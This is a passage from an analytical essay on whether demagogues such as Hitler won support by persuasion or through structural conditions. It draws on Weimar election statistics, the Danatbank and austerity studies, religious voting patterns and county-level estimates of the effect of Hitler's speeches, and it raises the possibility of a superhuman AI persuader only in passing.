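# Charismatic demagogues: the power of persuasion and the role of structural conditions

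## What the question is and how it can be tested

A demagogue is a leader who seeks power by appealing to popular grievances and prejudices, usually against an elite or an outgroup. The best-known examples of the twentieth century are Adolf Hitler in Germany and Benito Mussolini in Italy. In the United States, the radio priest Charles Coughlin and the Louisiana politician Huey Long built large followings in the 1930s. All four were gifted speakers, and a common explanation of their success is that they talked masses of people into supporting them. The rival explanation emphasizes structural conditions, meaning circumstances the speaker did not create by speaking, such as economic crisis, existing prejudice, weak institutions, party organization, and the interests of elites. The first explanation also matters for artificial intelligence, because if a human speaker could win over masses of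 people, a superhuman persuader (a hypothetical AI that persuades clearly better than the best human persuaders, across people and subjects) might do much more.

In May 1928, Hitler's National Socialist party (NSDAP) won 2.6% of the vote for the Reichstag, the German parliament. In July 1932 it won 37.3%. Hitler led the party in both elections and had the same gift for speaking, so that gift alone cannot account for the difference.

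| Date | Event | Nazi share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| November 1923 | Hitler's attempted coup in Munich, the Beer Hall Putsch, fails; police arrest him | |
| End of 1924 | Hitler leaves prison on parole | |
| March 1925 | Bavaria bans him from speaking in public; Prussia, Saxony, Hamburg and other states follow | |
| January to May 1927 | Saxony, Bavaria, Hamburg, Baden and Lübeck lift their bans | |
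| 20 May 1928 | Reichstag election | 2.6% |
| 16 November 1928 | Prussia and Anhalt lift their bans | |
| 14 September 1930 | Reichstag election | 18.3% |
| 13 March and 10 April 1932 | Hitler loses the presidential election to Paul von Hindenburg | 30.1%, then 36.7% |
| 31 July 1932 | Reichstag election | 37.3% |
| 6 November 1932 | Reichstag election | 33.1% |
| 30 January 1933 | Hindenburg appoints Hitler chancellor | |
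| 5 March 1933 | Reichstag election, amid arrests and intimidation | 43.9% |

The Reichstag percentages are calculated from the official vote counts in *Die Wahlen zum Deutschen Reichstag von 1919 bis 1933*. The dates of the speaking bans come from *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert 2018), and the presidential results come from *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues 2015). The March 1933 result in the last row needs caution because *Wahlen in der Weimarer Republik*, a fact sheet from the Bundestag, today's German parliament, treats that vote as only partly democratic.

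The national results in the table cannot separate the effect of Hitler's speeches from that of the Great Depression, because he spoke more often as economic hardship grew. The Depression began between the first two elections. Prussia, which held more than half of Germany's people, still had its speaking ban in place in May 1928, so the 2.6% partly reflects a campaign in which Hitler could not address most of the country in public. Selb and Munzert count 84 appearances between the 1928 and 1930 elections and 243 in the run-up to the presidential and Reichstag elections of 1932.

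Two other election results fit the speaker theory badly. In May 1924, soon after hyperinflation and with Hitler in custody, a joint list of Nazis and another far-right party took 6.5% of the vote, more than twice the NSDAP's share in 1928. Between July and November 1932, the party lost about two million votes even though Hitler was still its leading speaker. Neither result is conclusive, in part because the 1924 list was not purely Nazi, but both are reasons to look for better evidence than the party's overall rise.

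### What "charismatic" means

The sociologist Max Weber defined charisma by how followers regard a leader, whereas in everyday speech the word means personal magnetism. He took the term from the vocabulary of early Christianity. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority as legitimate: the legality of rules, the sanctity of tradition, and devotion to the exceptional qualities of a particular person. Authority on the third ground is charismatic, whether or not the person really has those qualities. Weber therefore classed shamans, war heroes and a man he suspected might be a swindler together as charismatic.

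In his account, their recognition comes from enthusiasm, or from despair and hope. A leader will probably lose his charismatic authority if he goes without success for long, and above all if he brings his followers no benefit.

The question is how much of a demagogue's power comes from the person and how much from the circumstances. In *Reviving Metapersonal Charisma in Max Weber*, Barisione (2023) argues that for a century readers have taken up only the personal half of Weber's theory, largely from a lecture he gave in 1919. Elsewhere Weber described village magicians and war heroes who have little influence in ordinary times until a drought or a military threat "activates" their charisma. Barisione treats the crisis as the cause and the leader's charismatic standing as the effect. That may go further than Weber did, since he also wrote that charismatic powers develop only where the germ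 of them already exists. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) also emphasizes followers, tracing charismatic authority more to their recognition of leaders than to leaders' magnetism.

If charisma consists in followers' recognition, then saying that people followed Hitler because he was charismatic is close to saying that they followed him because they followed him. A test needs a cause that researchers can observe separately from people's support for him, such as a speech in a certain town on a certain day, or a radio signal that reaches one valley but not the next.

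### Conversion, activation and coordination

If a town hears a speech and then votes more heavily for the speaker's party, there are several possible explanations, with very different implications for how powerful the speaker is.

The most impressive form of persuasion would be conversion, in which people adopt a view they did not hold and were not inclined to hold. If speeches convert people, they should persuade even listeners with no prior leaning towards the message, and in places with no history of the prejudice in question. Rival parties should lose settled supporters, and the new opinions should outlast the campaign, at least for a while.

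Activation requires less of the speaker than conversion does. The message makes people act or vote on a view or grievance they already had, as when a ruined shopkeeper who has blamed the republic for years finally votes against it. Gains from activation should be concentrated where the grievance already existed, and the speaker should have little effect elsewhere. Some gains will come from people who had previously stayed at home, so turnout may rise without other parties losing voters. Activation and conversion are hard to separate in practice, since people can be half inclined to a view, but the two extremes should produce different geographic patterns of support.

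Both allow for backlash, in which people exposed to a message move away from it. A listener who dislikes the message can disbelieve it, think worse of the speaker, and vote for the other side.

A public message can coordinate people by showing them what others will do, or what will go unpunished, without changing anyone's views. For example, someone who already hates his Jewish neighbours hears the state radio abuse Jews every evening and concludes that the police will not protect them. Coordination should affect acts whose risk depends on other people, such as joining a march or denouncing a neighbour, more than votes in a secret ballot. A broadcast that everyone knows everyone else has heard should also work better than the same words in a private letter.

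Adena and colleagues use backlash, where propaganda reduces the behavior it promotes, to distinguish persuasion from coordination. A signal that an act will go unpunished gives nobody a reason to do less of it, even if they dislike the message. They found that Nazi propaganda reduced antisemitic acts in places with little history of antisemitism, so some listeners there must have been weighing the content. This inference seems right for the denunciations and hostile letters they measured. It is weaker for elections, because a rally that shows the Nazis' strength can also prompt their opponents to organize, which could reduce the Nazis' share of a town's vote without changing anyone's opinion.

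### Why "persuasion or structure" can be a false choice

Activation suggests why persuasion and structural conditions are hard to separate, since a speech that appeals to grievances depends on people already having them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a speaker wins over one in five people who have a serious grievance, and nobody else. He would win 1% of the electorate in good times, when 5% have such a grievance, and 8% in a depression, when 40% do.

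Removing the speaker would eliminate all 8 percentage points, and removing the depression would eliminate 7. Because these losses add up to 15, they can't be shares of the 8 points, and no other accounting method can divide the credit between the two causes. When causes multiply each other's effects, it makes more sense to ask how much a speaker adds at a given level of grievance, and how much a crisis adds with a given speaker.

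Even if a study finds that economic conditions had a large effect, speakers may also have mattered. Speeches that had a large effect in 1932 might still have failed in 1928.

### How researchers separate cause from coincidence

Researchers cannot randomly assign Hitler's speeches to towns in Weimar Germany, so they compare places. Simply comparing the towns he visited with those he did not cannot isolate the effect of his speeches, because his party chose where he spoke. If it sent him where support was already growing, the party would have gained more support in those towns even if his speeches had persuaded no one.

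Difference-in-differences deals with part of this by comparing changes instead of levels. If the Nazi share rises from 18% to 38% in visited counties and from 17% to 36% in similar unvisited ones, the estimated effect of a visit is 20 minus 19, or 1 percentage point. Looking only at the visited counties would have attributed all 20 points to Hitler's visits. The method assumes that without the visits both groups would have changed by the same amount. Selb and Munzert try to make this plausible by matching each visited county with an unvisited one that had a similar predicted chance of a visit. They also exclude nearby counties from the comparison group, because people from those counties may have come to hear the speech and been influenced by it.

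Even a sound estimate of this kind is limited, because county totals do not show whose behaviour changed. Selb and Munzert point out that a higher Nazi share after a visit might come from loyal supporters who attended and then persuaded their neighbours, or from violence that kept opponents away from the polls. The comparison also misses any influence that raised the Nazi share equally in both groups of counties, as Hitler's fame in the national press may have done. It therefore measures only the effect of one more local appearance, which is narrower than the effect of having Hitler as leader.

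Listeners are hard to compare with non-listeners because households choose whether to buy a radio, and those that do may be richer or more urban. Researchers usually address this with an instrumental variable, which changes people's exposure to a message but affects their vote in no other way. Signal strength is a good candidate because it depends on transmitters and the hills between them and a town. Suppose that towns with a strong signal have 10 percentage points more listeners than otherwise similar towns with a weak one, and that their Nazi vote is 1 point lower. If the signal affects the vote only through listening, each additional point of listeners lowers the Nazi vote by a tenth of a point.

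The comparison is weak if places differ in more than radio reception. Engineers tend to put transmitters near cities, and cities vote differently for many reasons. Adena and colleagues therefore predict reception from the location and power of the transmitters, compare the same localities over time, and run placebo tests, which check whether access to radio appears to affect outcomes from before the stations carried political news. If it did, something other than the broadcasts would be responsible. They found no such effect.

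### The persuasion rate

An effect of 1 point on the vote may be a lot or a little, depending on how many people heard the message and how many were left to win over. Economists adjust for both with the persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message, and not already doing what it asks, who do it because of the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, give the formula as

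f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here T is a group the campaign targets and C is a comparison group. The y terms are the shares of each group that take the action the message promotes, and the e terms are the shares that receive the message. The last term, y0, is the share that would have taken the action with no message. Researchers rarely observe y0 and usually use yC in its place.

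Take an invented broadcast campaign for a party. In towns with good reception half the voters hear it and 34% vote for the party. In towns with poor reception 10% hear it and 30% vote for the party. The gap in votes is 0.04 and the gap in exposure 0.40, which gives 0.10. Dividing by the 0.70 who were not voting for the party anyway gives about 0.143, a persuasion rate of 14.3%. So a 4-point difference at the polls means that roughly one in seven persuadable listeners came over. (Some people in the comparison towns heard the broadcasts too, so the true y0 is nearer 29% and the rate nearer 14.1%. The shortcut does little harm here.)

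For comparison, DellaVigna and Gentzkow report a persuasion rate of 15.6% for an experiment in which canvassers in New Haven urged people door to door to vote, and 1.0% for mailed cards with the same content. Both figures are for turnout in a congressional election, and persuading someone to vote is surely easier than persuading a Social Democrat to vote for Hitler.

The measure has flaws. It is a net figure, so a message that wins over ten people and repels ten others scores zero. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the standard calculation often overstates the true causal rate. The measure also does not identify the mechanism, so a rate of 14% could reflect conversion, activation or coordination.

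### Lazarsfeld and "minimal effects"

The distinction between activating voters and converting them goes back to Paul Lazarsfeld, who was born in Vienna in 1901 to Jewish parents prominent in socialist politics. Selb and Munzert describe him as a refugee scholar who began studying campaigns after watching the influence Hitler seemed to have. According to Pooley (2023), in *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge*, however, Lazarsfeld came to the United States on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship in 1933 and arranged to stay after the fascist takeover in Austria the next year. He first studied the audience for educational radio. Rockefeller money also paid for his study of the 1940 presidential election in Erie County, Ohio.

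Interviewers questioned the same cross-section of voters every month for the six months before the election and once more after it, as Lingua Franca's *Do the People Choose?* recounts. This new design suited the question because it let Lazarsfeld see which voters had changed their preference, and from what, which county totals cannot show.

*The People's Choice*, published in 1944 by Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, found that few voters switched parties during the campaign. Campaigning mostly activated existing leanings or strengthened choices voters had already made, the subject of Lazarsfeld's chapter *The Reinforcement Effect*. The media very rarely converted anyone, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that the few who did switch had, if anything, less exposure to the campaign than the others. Conversation seemed to matter more than the media. Lazarsfeld and his co-authors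 proposed that media messages travel in two steps, first to locally respected "opinion leaders" and from them to everyone else.

Later surveys reached similar conclusions, and the view that campaigns have "minimal effects" dominated research for decades. Historians have since questioned the story that rigorous surveys corrected a naive belief in the media's power. Pooley (2006), in *Fifteen Pages that Shook the Field*, traces that story to a short account that Lazarsfeld himself wrote with Elihu Katz. Simonson, in *The Rise and Fall of the Limited Effects Model*, argues that critics in the 1970s and 1980s partly invented the "model" they attacked. Lazarsfeld thought propaganda could work. During the Second World War he advised American agencies on how to make theirs effective, and he consistently recommended backing up broadcasts with face-to-face persuasion.

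A more basic reason for caution about Erie County is that two well-funded sides campaign at once in an American presidential race, and their efforts may largely cancel out. Selb and Munzert call this a least likely case for finding strong effects. They consider Hitler's campaign, which far outdid his rivals' and used aircraft and loudspeakers to reach more of the country, close to the most likely case.

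## How far economic crisis explains the Nazi vote

Hitler was free to speak in Bavaria from March 1927, more than a year before the election in which his party won 2.6% of the national vote. Bavaria is a better test of the effect of his speeches than Prussia, where the speaking ban lasted until the autumn of 1928 and the Depression followed so soon that either the speeches or the Depression could explain the party's later gains. Bavarians heard Hitler through more than two years of fairly ordinary times, but the party's breakthrough came only in September 1930, so his speeches alone were evidently not enough to produce it.

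The Depression may not fully explain the Nazi vote, because the party also changed. According to *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022), the Nazis stopped publicly advocating violent revolution after 1928 and emphasized legal routes to power, which made them more acceptable to middle- and upper-class voters. They also campaigned in a referendum against the Young Plan, a new schedule for Germany's reparations payments, and Hitler made contacts among businessmen. Some of the party's later gains may therefore be due to its new respectability, not only to the slump or Hitler's more frequent speeches.

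Comparing towns within Germany avoids some of this problem, because every town faced the same Hitler and much the same national party, but some lost far more in the slump than others. If hardship drove the Nazi vote, the party should have gained more in those towns.

### A bank failure and a program of cuts

In July 1931 Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, collapsed after a large textile firm defaulted on its loans. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the banks closed for three weeks. Doerr and colleagues compared 209 cities, counting a city as exposed to the collapse if Danatbank had a branch there or if firms connected to the bank held an above-average share of local company assets.

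Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi share of the vote rose by 17.2 percentage points in the average city. It rose 2.9 points more in cities exposed to Danatbank than in similar unexposed ones. Incomes fell by about 14% on average, and by a further 7.8 points in exposed cities. Earlier trends do not seem to explain the difference in votes, since exposure did not predict Nazi support in any federal election before the bank collapsed.

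The effect is real but fairly small. About 46% of the cities were exposed, so the extra 2.9 points in those cities account for roughly 1.3 points of the average gain. The banking crisis as a whole may have had a larger effect, because the panic spread everywhere and a comparison between cities can't measure effects common to all of them.

Exposure to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazi gain in cities where antisemitic parties had won votes before the First World War, compared with 1.9 points elsewhere. Doerr and colleagues found almost the same gap when they measured old antisemitism by historical pogroms, many of them medieval. But among cities with no exposure to the bank, the Nazis did not generally gain more in those with a history of antisemitism.

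Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi newspapers blamed him personally for the crisis. Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis and did similar damage to local incomes, but the press paid its managers much less attention, and its failure produced no comparable surge in Nazi votes. Doerr and colleagues found that falling incomes accounted for no more than a tenth of the effect of Danatbank's failure on the Nazi vote.

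A purely economic explanation does not easily account for this. Voters seem to have responded to a story about who had caused their losses, and the story worked best on people already inclined to believe it, which looks like activation. It is less clear how much of this response was due to Nazi propagandists, because mainstream newspapers also focused on Goldschmidt and the authorities banned the national Nazi press for much of the crisis.

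Government policy added to the hardship. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, studied how these measures affected the four elections from 1930 to 1933. The cuts were national, but they hit cities harder if they relied more on money from the central government.

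The study's main comparison follows the same cities over time. Spending one standard deviation lower was associated with a Nazi vote share 0.42 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.68). A standard deviation measures how widely observations typically differ. Cuts to health and welfare budgets had the largest effect. The researchers also paired neighboring districts on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different state budgets. Tighter budgets were again associated with more Nazi votes, with main estimates of 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations.

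The evidence on taxes is less consistent. Districts where wage taxes rose more had larger Nazi gains by March 1933, but tax rises had almost no relationship with Nazi gains in the two elections of 1932, which were much freer. Like the study of Danatbank, this one doesn't show how much smaller the national rise would have been if Brüning had spent more.

Twelve days after Brüning's last emergency decree, Hitler issued a pamphlet predicting that the decree would "help my party to victory".

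### Which voters moved

Unemployment rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932, but the unemployed mostly voted for parties other than the Nazis. In *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, King, Rosen and colleagues (2008) estimated how different occupations voted, using election and census results from 681 precincts that covered nearly all of Germany.

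It is difficult to determine which groups voted Nazi because the ballot was secret. The records show how many people in a precinct voted Nazi and how many were shopkeepers, but not how many shopkeepers voted Nazi. A simple correlation can mislead, since a precinct with many blue-collar workers might have a high Nazi vote because of its white-collar residents.

Some conclusions follow from the totals alone. Suppose a precinct has 1,000 voters, of whom 600 are self-employed, and the Nazis win 700 votes. Even if all 400 other voters chose the Nazis, at least 300 of the self-employed must have done so too. King and colleagues calculated such limits for every precinct and used a statistical model to estimate where the true figures lay within them. With five occupational groups and six voting categories, they had to estimate 30 numbers per precinct from 11 known totals, so the estimates depend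 heavily on the model.

King and colleagues found that the Nazis did best among people whom the slump had made poorer but who were at little risk of losing their jobs. This group, which they call the "working poor", included shopkeepers, artisans, small farmers, domestic workers, and people who worked in a relative's business. In Protestant areas, blue- and white-collar employees voted Nazi at about the national rate. The unemployed did so less often, and turned disproportionately to the Communists and, in Protestant areas, also to the Social Democrats.

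The parties' programs explain this pattern. The Communists designed their policies for the unemployed, while the Nazis promoted private property and promised relief to small businesses. In March 1930 the Nazis also published a detailed farm program. Their support among farm workers in Protestant areas, which had been weak in 1924 and 1928, then rose steeply.

The direction of the model's estimates is more reliable than their exact sizes. Estimated Nazi support in July 1932 among the self-employed in Protestant areas with high unemployment is over 90%, which is hard to believe of any large group. The estimates also show strong support for the Social Democrats and the Catholic parties among the self-employed in Catholic areas with high unemployment. King and colleagues could not explain this result and suggest it may come from the limits of their method.

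They also estimated where the Nazis' new voters came from. The table gives the share of each party's 1930 voters who chose the Nazis in July 1932. Each range covers the estimates for areas with low, medium and high unemployment.

| Choice in 1930 | Moved to the Nazis, Protestant areas | Moved to the Nazis, Catholic areas |
|---|---|---|
| Communists | 1–2% | 4–6% |
| Social Democrats and Catholic parties | 4–16% | 1–4% |
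| Nationalist right (DNVP) | 15–34% | 34–62% |
| Liberal parties | 13–26% | 37–84% |
| Did not vote, or voted for a small party | 49–51% | 15–20% |

If Hitler had converted people on a large scale, he should have won many voters from parties whose views were far from his own. He took hardly any from the Communists and few from the Social Democrats and the Catholic parties, except in some Protestant areas. His new voters came mostly from the nationalist right, the collapsing liberal parties, and people who had not voted or had backed small parties. Liberal voters are the most likely to have been converted, but they also included many small businessmen whom the slump was ruining.

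King and colleagues conclude that the voting was "ordinary", in that people hurt by a bad economy punished the established parties and chose the alternative that best suited their interests. Their design supports only part of this, because they measured each group's support relative to the national average and say little about why that average rose from under 3% of eligible voters to 31%. Any appeal Hitler had to all groups equally would be part of the average, so the study can't detect it.

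### Why Catholics mostly held out

The largest differences in the Nazi vote were religious and had little to do with the economy. King and colleagues estimate that 44% of Protestants voted for the Nazis, compared with 16% of Catholics. Spenkuch and Tillmann (2017) report in *Who voted (and didn't) for Hitler, and why?* that an area's religious makeup explains more of the geographic variation in the Nazi vote than all other available variables combined.

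Catholics and Protestants also differed in ways other than religion, which might explain the gap in their support for the Nazis. Spenkuch and Tillmann's working paper, *Elite Influence?* (2014), addresses this problem by using a sixteenth-century peace treaty that let princes decide the religion of their territories. Whether a village was Catholic in 1932 often depended on a ruler's choice hundreds of years earlier, which probably had little to do with the Depression.

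There are two main explanations for the gap. Spenkuch and Tillmann emphasize the clergy. Catholic bishops warned against Nazism and most priests followed them, but some priests openly sympathized with the Nazis. Where one of these "brown priests" served, Catholics and Protestants voted much more alike. King and colleagues put more weight on material interests. The Catholic parties had ties to local welfare programs, and the Nazis' rule against dividing farms between heirs did not suit the small farms of the mostly Catholic south and west.

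The evidence from the brown priests supports the first explanation, because a priest's politics did not change the inheritance rules his parishioners faced. It is not conclusive, since a priest might have come to support the Nazis because his village already did. Spenkuch and Tillmann also find that Catholic resistance collapsed across the country after the bishops dropped their opposition to Hitler, which fits the same explanation. But the bishops did this in 1933, when Hitler was already chancellor and ordinary Catholics had their own reasons to stop resisting.

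The clergy's influence also had limits. Priests warned against the radical left too, with little success. Spenkuch and Tillmann found no religious gap in regions where Catholics had already been ignoring the Church's pressure to vote for the Centre Party, the main Catholic party. Priests seem to have influenced mainly people who already tended to follow their advice.

Becker and Voth (2022), in *From the Death of God to the Rise of Hitler*, found more Nazi support where Christianity had only shallow roots. They argue that the party attracted people by acting as a substitute religion, with its own rituals and promises of redemption. On this view, the strength of people's attachment to a church mattered, as well as what its clergy told them.

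Catholics lived through the same Depression and the same Nazi campaign as their Protestant neighbors, but far fewer of them voted for Hitler. This also complicates the Bavarian comparison, because most Bavarians were Catholic and some of Hitler's early weakness there may reflect the Church's opposition.

### The Communists' campaign

Economic misery alone does not explain the Nazi vote, since it should have helped the Communists about as much. They campaigned hard on poverty and unemployment and had more to offer the unemployed. Yet between 1928 and November 1932 their share of the vote rose only from 10.6% to 16.9%, while the Nazi share rose from 2.6% to 33.1%.

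The Communists campaigned hard for the election of July 1932, so lack of effort was not the problem. Watson's *Revolutionary Mass Propaganda* reports that the party, by its own count, issued 45 million flyers and three million posters. Its organization in the Chemnitz area held 260 public meetings in six weeks. One group of Berlin activists hired a motorboat, hung an eight-metre banner against the government from its side, and cruised through working-class districts until the police stopped them.

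The Communist Party was poor, however. Many of its members were unemployed and could not pay their dues. Its Chemnitz organization had 700 marks for posters, while the local Nazis spent 11,000 to 12,000. Ernst Thälmann, its leader, drew about 80,000 people to a Berlin stadium that July. In the second half of the month, Hitler flew to rallies at fifty open-air venues, the largest of which drew 180,000.

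The Communists also limited their own appeal. Their leaders despised elections and told speakers to say that voting could not defeat fascism. Their main target was the Social Democrats, who were competing for the same workers. A shopkeeper facing ruin had little reason to support a party that wanted to expropriate private property.

A better speaker than Thälmann might have won the Communists more votes, but comparing them with the Nazis can't establish this, because the two parties also differed in money, program and attitude to elections. The comparison does show that hardship could benefit more than one party, and that the size of the slump does not explain why the Nazis gained so much more from it.

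Galofré-Vilà and colleagues note that the Nazi vote fell in November 1932, after Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, began to ease austerity. If the Nazis lost votes simply because people were less desperate, the Communist vote should have fallen too, but it rose by about two percentage points. One possible reason is that Papen had cut social insurance for the unemployed, while his tax credits and employment subsidies helped businesses more. The Nazis' losses may also have had little to do with the economy. King and colleagues estimate that most of the voters who left the party did not vote.

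### Depressions without fascism

Other countries had severe slumps without anything like the Nazi breakthrough. The United States is the closest comparison, as the only other major industrial country with a decline as severe as Germany's. Unemployment there was also very high, but American elections did not radicalize in the same way. Mussolini took office in Italy in 1922, so fascism did not require the Great Depression either.

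De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013), in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, studied 171 elections in 28 countries and found that right-wing parties opposed to the political system did better where the economy had performed badly over a long period. One or two bad years made much less difference. This helps explain why a long slump was dangerous in Germany, but not why Germany differed from the United States, whose slump also lasted for years.

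They also found that voting systems affected how well such parties did. Germany allotted seats in proportion to votes, which made it easy for small parties to enter parliament. But this may not explain how the Nazis became a large party. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues cite the historian Richard Evans, who argued that a different system might have given the Nazis even more seats.

King and colleagues mention two other explanations for the American case. Sidney Verba and Kay Lehman Schlozman pointed to Americans' individualism and optimism about the future, while Roger Myerson emphasized defects in the Weimar constitution. Both are plausible, but Germany and the United States differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

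## What Hitler's speeches and Nazi marches did to the vote before 1933

The Nazis gained far more from the slump than the Communists did, and Hitler's speeches are one possible reason. He made 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and the election of March 1933. Selb and Munzert put the combined audience at 4.5 million or more, counting people each time they came. The true total was probably higher, because they could find no crowd figures for 93 events.

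State governments banned Hitler's speeches, evidently because they feared them. While the bans were in force, police reported smaller crowds at Nazi meetings, and the party did badly in state elections in Saxony, Mecklenburg-Schwerin and Thuringia. The bans may have hurt the party, but it was also recovering from a failed coup while the economy improved, so it might have struggled even if Hitler had been free to speak. Its poor results helped convince officials that he was no longer dangerous, and the 1928 election seemed to confirm their view.

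Hitler's average audience grew from about 1,900 before the 1928 election to about 18,500 before the July 1932 election, according to the appendix to Selb and Munzert. More people came because there was now a depression and because the party was already large, so the crowds were partly a result of the party's success. Hitler is unlikely to have improved enough as a speaker to explain a nearly tenfold increase.

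Nazi accounts made the crowds look even bigger. Calvin University's *Hitler Over Germany* reproduces photographs from a party book about Hitler's flights in April 1932. The book claimed crowds of 200,000 in Berlin and over 100,000 in Görlitz. Selb and Munzert used police figures where possible and otherwise scaled down newspaper figures. Their highest estimate for any event in the six years is 100,000.

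### Where Hitler spoke

Selb and Munzert counted a county as visited if Hitler had appeared within 10 km of its main town since the previous election. They then estimated the chance of a visit for each of 1,000 counties, based on the size of the electorate, the earlier Nazi vote, the strength of the local party, the distance to the nearest airfield, and how close the party was to winning or losing a seat. They also accounted for whether Hitler had been there before and whether Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker, had appeared there. Goebbels tended to speak in the same places as Hitler, so if they had ignored him, they might have credited Hitler with votes that Goebbels had won.

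They then paired counties that were similar on this estimate and dropped the visited counties that had no close match. Of the 219 counties that Hitler visited before the July 1932 election, 160 remained.

The pairing matters because Hitler mostly visited populous places, and the Nazis generally did worse in cities than in the countryside. Without it, his visits misleadingly appear to have hurt the party in most elections.

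### How much a visit added

The table shows the results for the paired counties, in percentage points. The shares are of all eligible voters, not of votes cast, so they are lower than the official results. The ranges are based on the standard errors in the appendix.

| Election | Counties compared | Change in Nazi or Hitler vote, unvisited counties | Extra change in visited counties | 95% range for the extra change |
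|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | 150 | +12.7 | +0.4 | −2.0 to +2.8 |
| April 1932 (presidential runoff) | 52 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 to +2.2 |
| July 1932 | 320 | +19.3 | −2.3 | −4.1 to −0.5 |
| November 1932 | 168 | −4.9 | +0.2 | −0.6 to +1.0 |
| March 1933 | 72 | +11.1 | +0.5 | −0.9 to +1.9 |

In three of the five elections, the extra change in counties Hitler visited is within a point of zero and could easily be due to chance. The September 1930 result matters most because that election was the party's breakthrough. The Nazi vote rose by 12.7 points in counties Hitler had not visited since the previous election and by 13.1 points in those he had. The estimate of this difference is imprecise, but even the top of its range, 2.8 points, is less than a quarter of the rise in counties he had not visited.

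In July 1932 the party made its largest gain of all, yet it gained 2.3 points less where Hitler had spoken. It seems unlikely that his speeches lost the party that many votes. Perhaps the visited counties still differed from their partners in some way that the pairing missed, although Selb and Munzert found no sign that the two groups had been moving apart before the visits, which counts against this explanation. But if the method can produce a puzzling loss of 2.3 points, it could also miss a real gain of 1 or 2 points.

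In 1930, turnout rose by 2.4 percentage points less in counties Hitler visited than in the counties paired with them, and the Communists seem to have lost a little ground in the visited counties. The Nazi share of the electorate hardly differed. This hints at an effect other than persuasion. Selb and Munzert think violence around the rallies may have kept opponents away from the polls. The pattern disappeared in later elections, perhaps because the party had reined in its stormtroopers.

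### Six days in April 1932

The one clear gain in votes came in the second round of the 1932 presidential election. Hindenburg, the incumbent, had won 49.5% of the vote in the first round. He then issued an emergency decree that limited the second campaign to six days, and he did not campaign himself. Hitler chartered a plane for a campaign for the first time and made 21 appearances across the country, as many as five in a day.

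Hitler's vote rose by 5.2 points in the counties he visited and by 4.0 points in the others, so most of his gain did not depend on a visit. The minor candidates from the first round, who together had won less than 7%, did not stand again, and their supporters needed someone else to vote for. Hitler finished with just under 37%, and he would still have lost if he had visited every county in Germany and gained the extra 1.2 points in each.

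In the April campaign, Hitler's opponent was absent, and people voted within days of hearing Hitler speak, before any effect could wear off. In the other elections, rival parties had weeks or months to respond. Selb and Munzert think these differences explain why his visits worked only in April.

The explanation is plausible, but it is based on 26 visited counties and their partners. If Hitler's visits had no effect, at least one of five independent comparisons would still pass the usual test of statistical significance about 23% of the time. Selb and Munzert also looked separately at visits shortly before the other elections, which should have had more effect if speeches wear off quickly. Visits in the last two weeks before the 1930 election seem to have raised the party's vote by 7.5 points, but that estimate is based on only 16 counties, and visits in the last four weeks seem to have lowered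 it by 1.7 points. Selb and Munzert call these results inconclusive.

### What the comparison of counties could miss

Most voters in a visited county did not hear Hitler speak. Before the 1930 election his average audience was about 4,900, and the average county had about 41,000 eligible voters. If everyone in such an audience lived in one average county, and one in ten switched to the Nazis because of the speech, the party would gain 1.2 points there. The 1930 estimate of the speeches' effect cannot rule out a gain of that size. So Hitler may have been quite persuasive to his audiences in 1930 and still have reached too few voters to affect the result much.

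That defense is weaker for the autumn of 1932, when his average audience was about 16,000. The same assumptions would imply a gain of almost 4 points, well above the top of the range for November. Real crowds included many people from elsewhere and many who already supported him, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But even a persuasive speaker can win over few people in an audience made up mostly of supporters.

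Leaving out nearby counties is a safeguard only if a speech's influence did not reach far, so Selb and Munzert also tried different distances, using 1930 results from 3,864 municipalities. Those within 5 km of a speech gained 2.4 points more than the municipalities they were paired with, though this could be chance. When everywhere within 25 km counted as visited, the estimate became a loss of 1.8 points. Speeches may have had an effect very close to the venue that a 10 km radius partly hides.

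Hitler's speeches showed no consistent sign of having larger effects where crowds were larger or where he visited repeatedly. This is evidence against the idea that a few large rallies won votes while many small ones lowered the average effect.

Before Hitler arrived to give a speech, local Nazis and their opponents put up posters, handed out leaflets and sabotaged each other's efforts. If his opponents worked harder because he was coming, they may have offset votes that his speech won. The estimates therefore measure the net effect of the speech and any extra campaigning the visit prompted on both sides.

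The party used rallies to raise money and recruit members as well as win votes, and Hitler tended to visit places where its local organization was weak. Selb and Munzert could not measure how much money the rallies raised. Their samples of membership records were too small to detect a rush of new members just after a speech, but they found no difference in local membership growth over the longer period until the next election.

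The largest gap in this evidence is the effect of Hitler's national reputation, which could have won votes in visited and unvisited counties alike. Selb and Munzert think this effect was limited because the Nazis had little access to radio, few people read the party's national newspaper, and Germany's press was mostly local. Their argument is more convincing for 1930 than for July 1932. By then Hitler had run in both rounds of that spring's presidential election, so probably few voters knew him only from local meetings.

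### Two marches through Hamburg

Unlike speeches, which reach people who choose to attend, marches also reach people who happen to live along the route. *Going Viral* (Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues, 2025) studied two Nazi marches through Hamburg on 17 and 20 April 1932, a week or so after the presidential runoff. The marches had 13,000 participants, including 9,300 party members, and drew thousands of spectators. The second took place by torchlight. Hamburg's strong labor movement made the city unfriendly territory for the Nazis.

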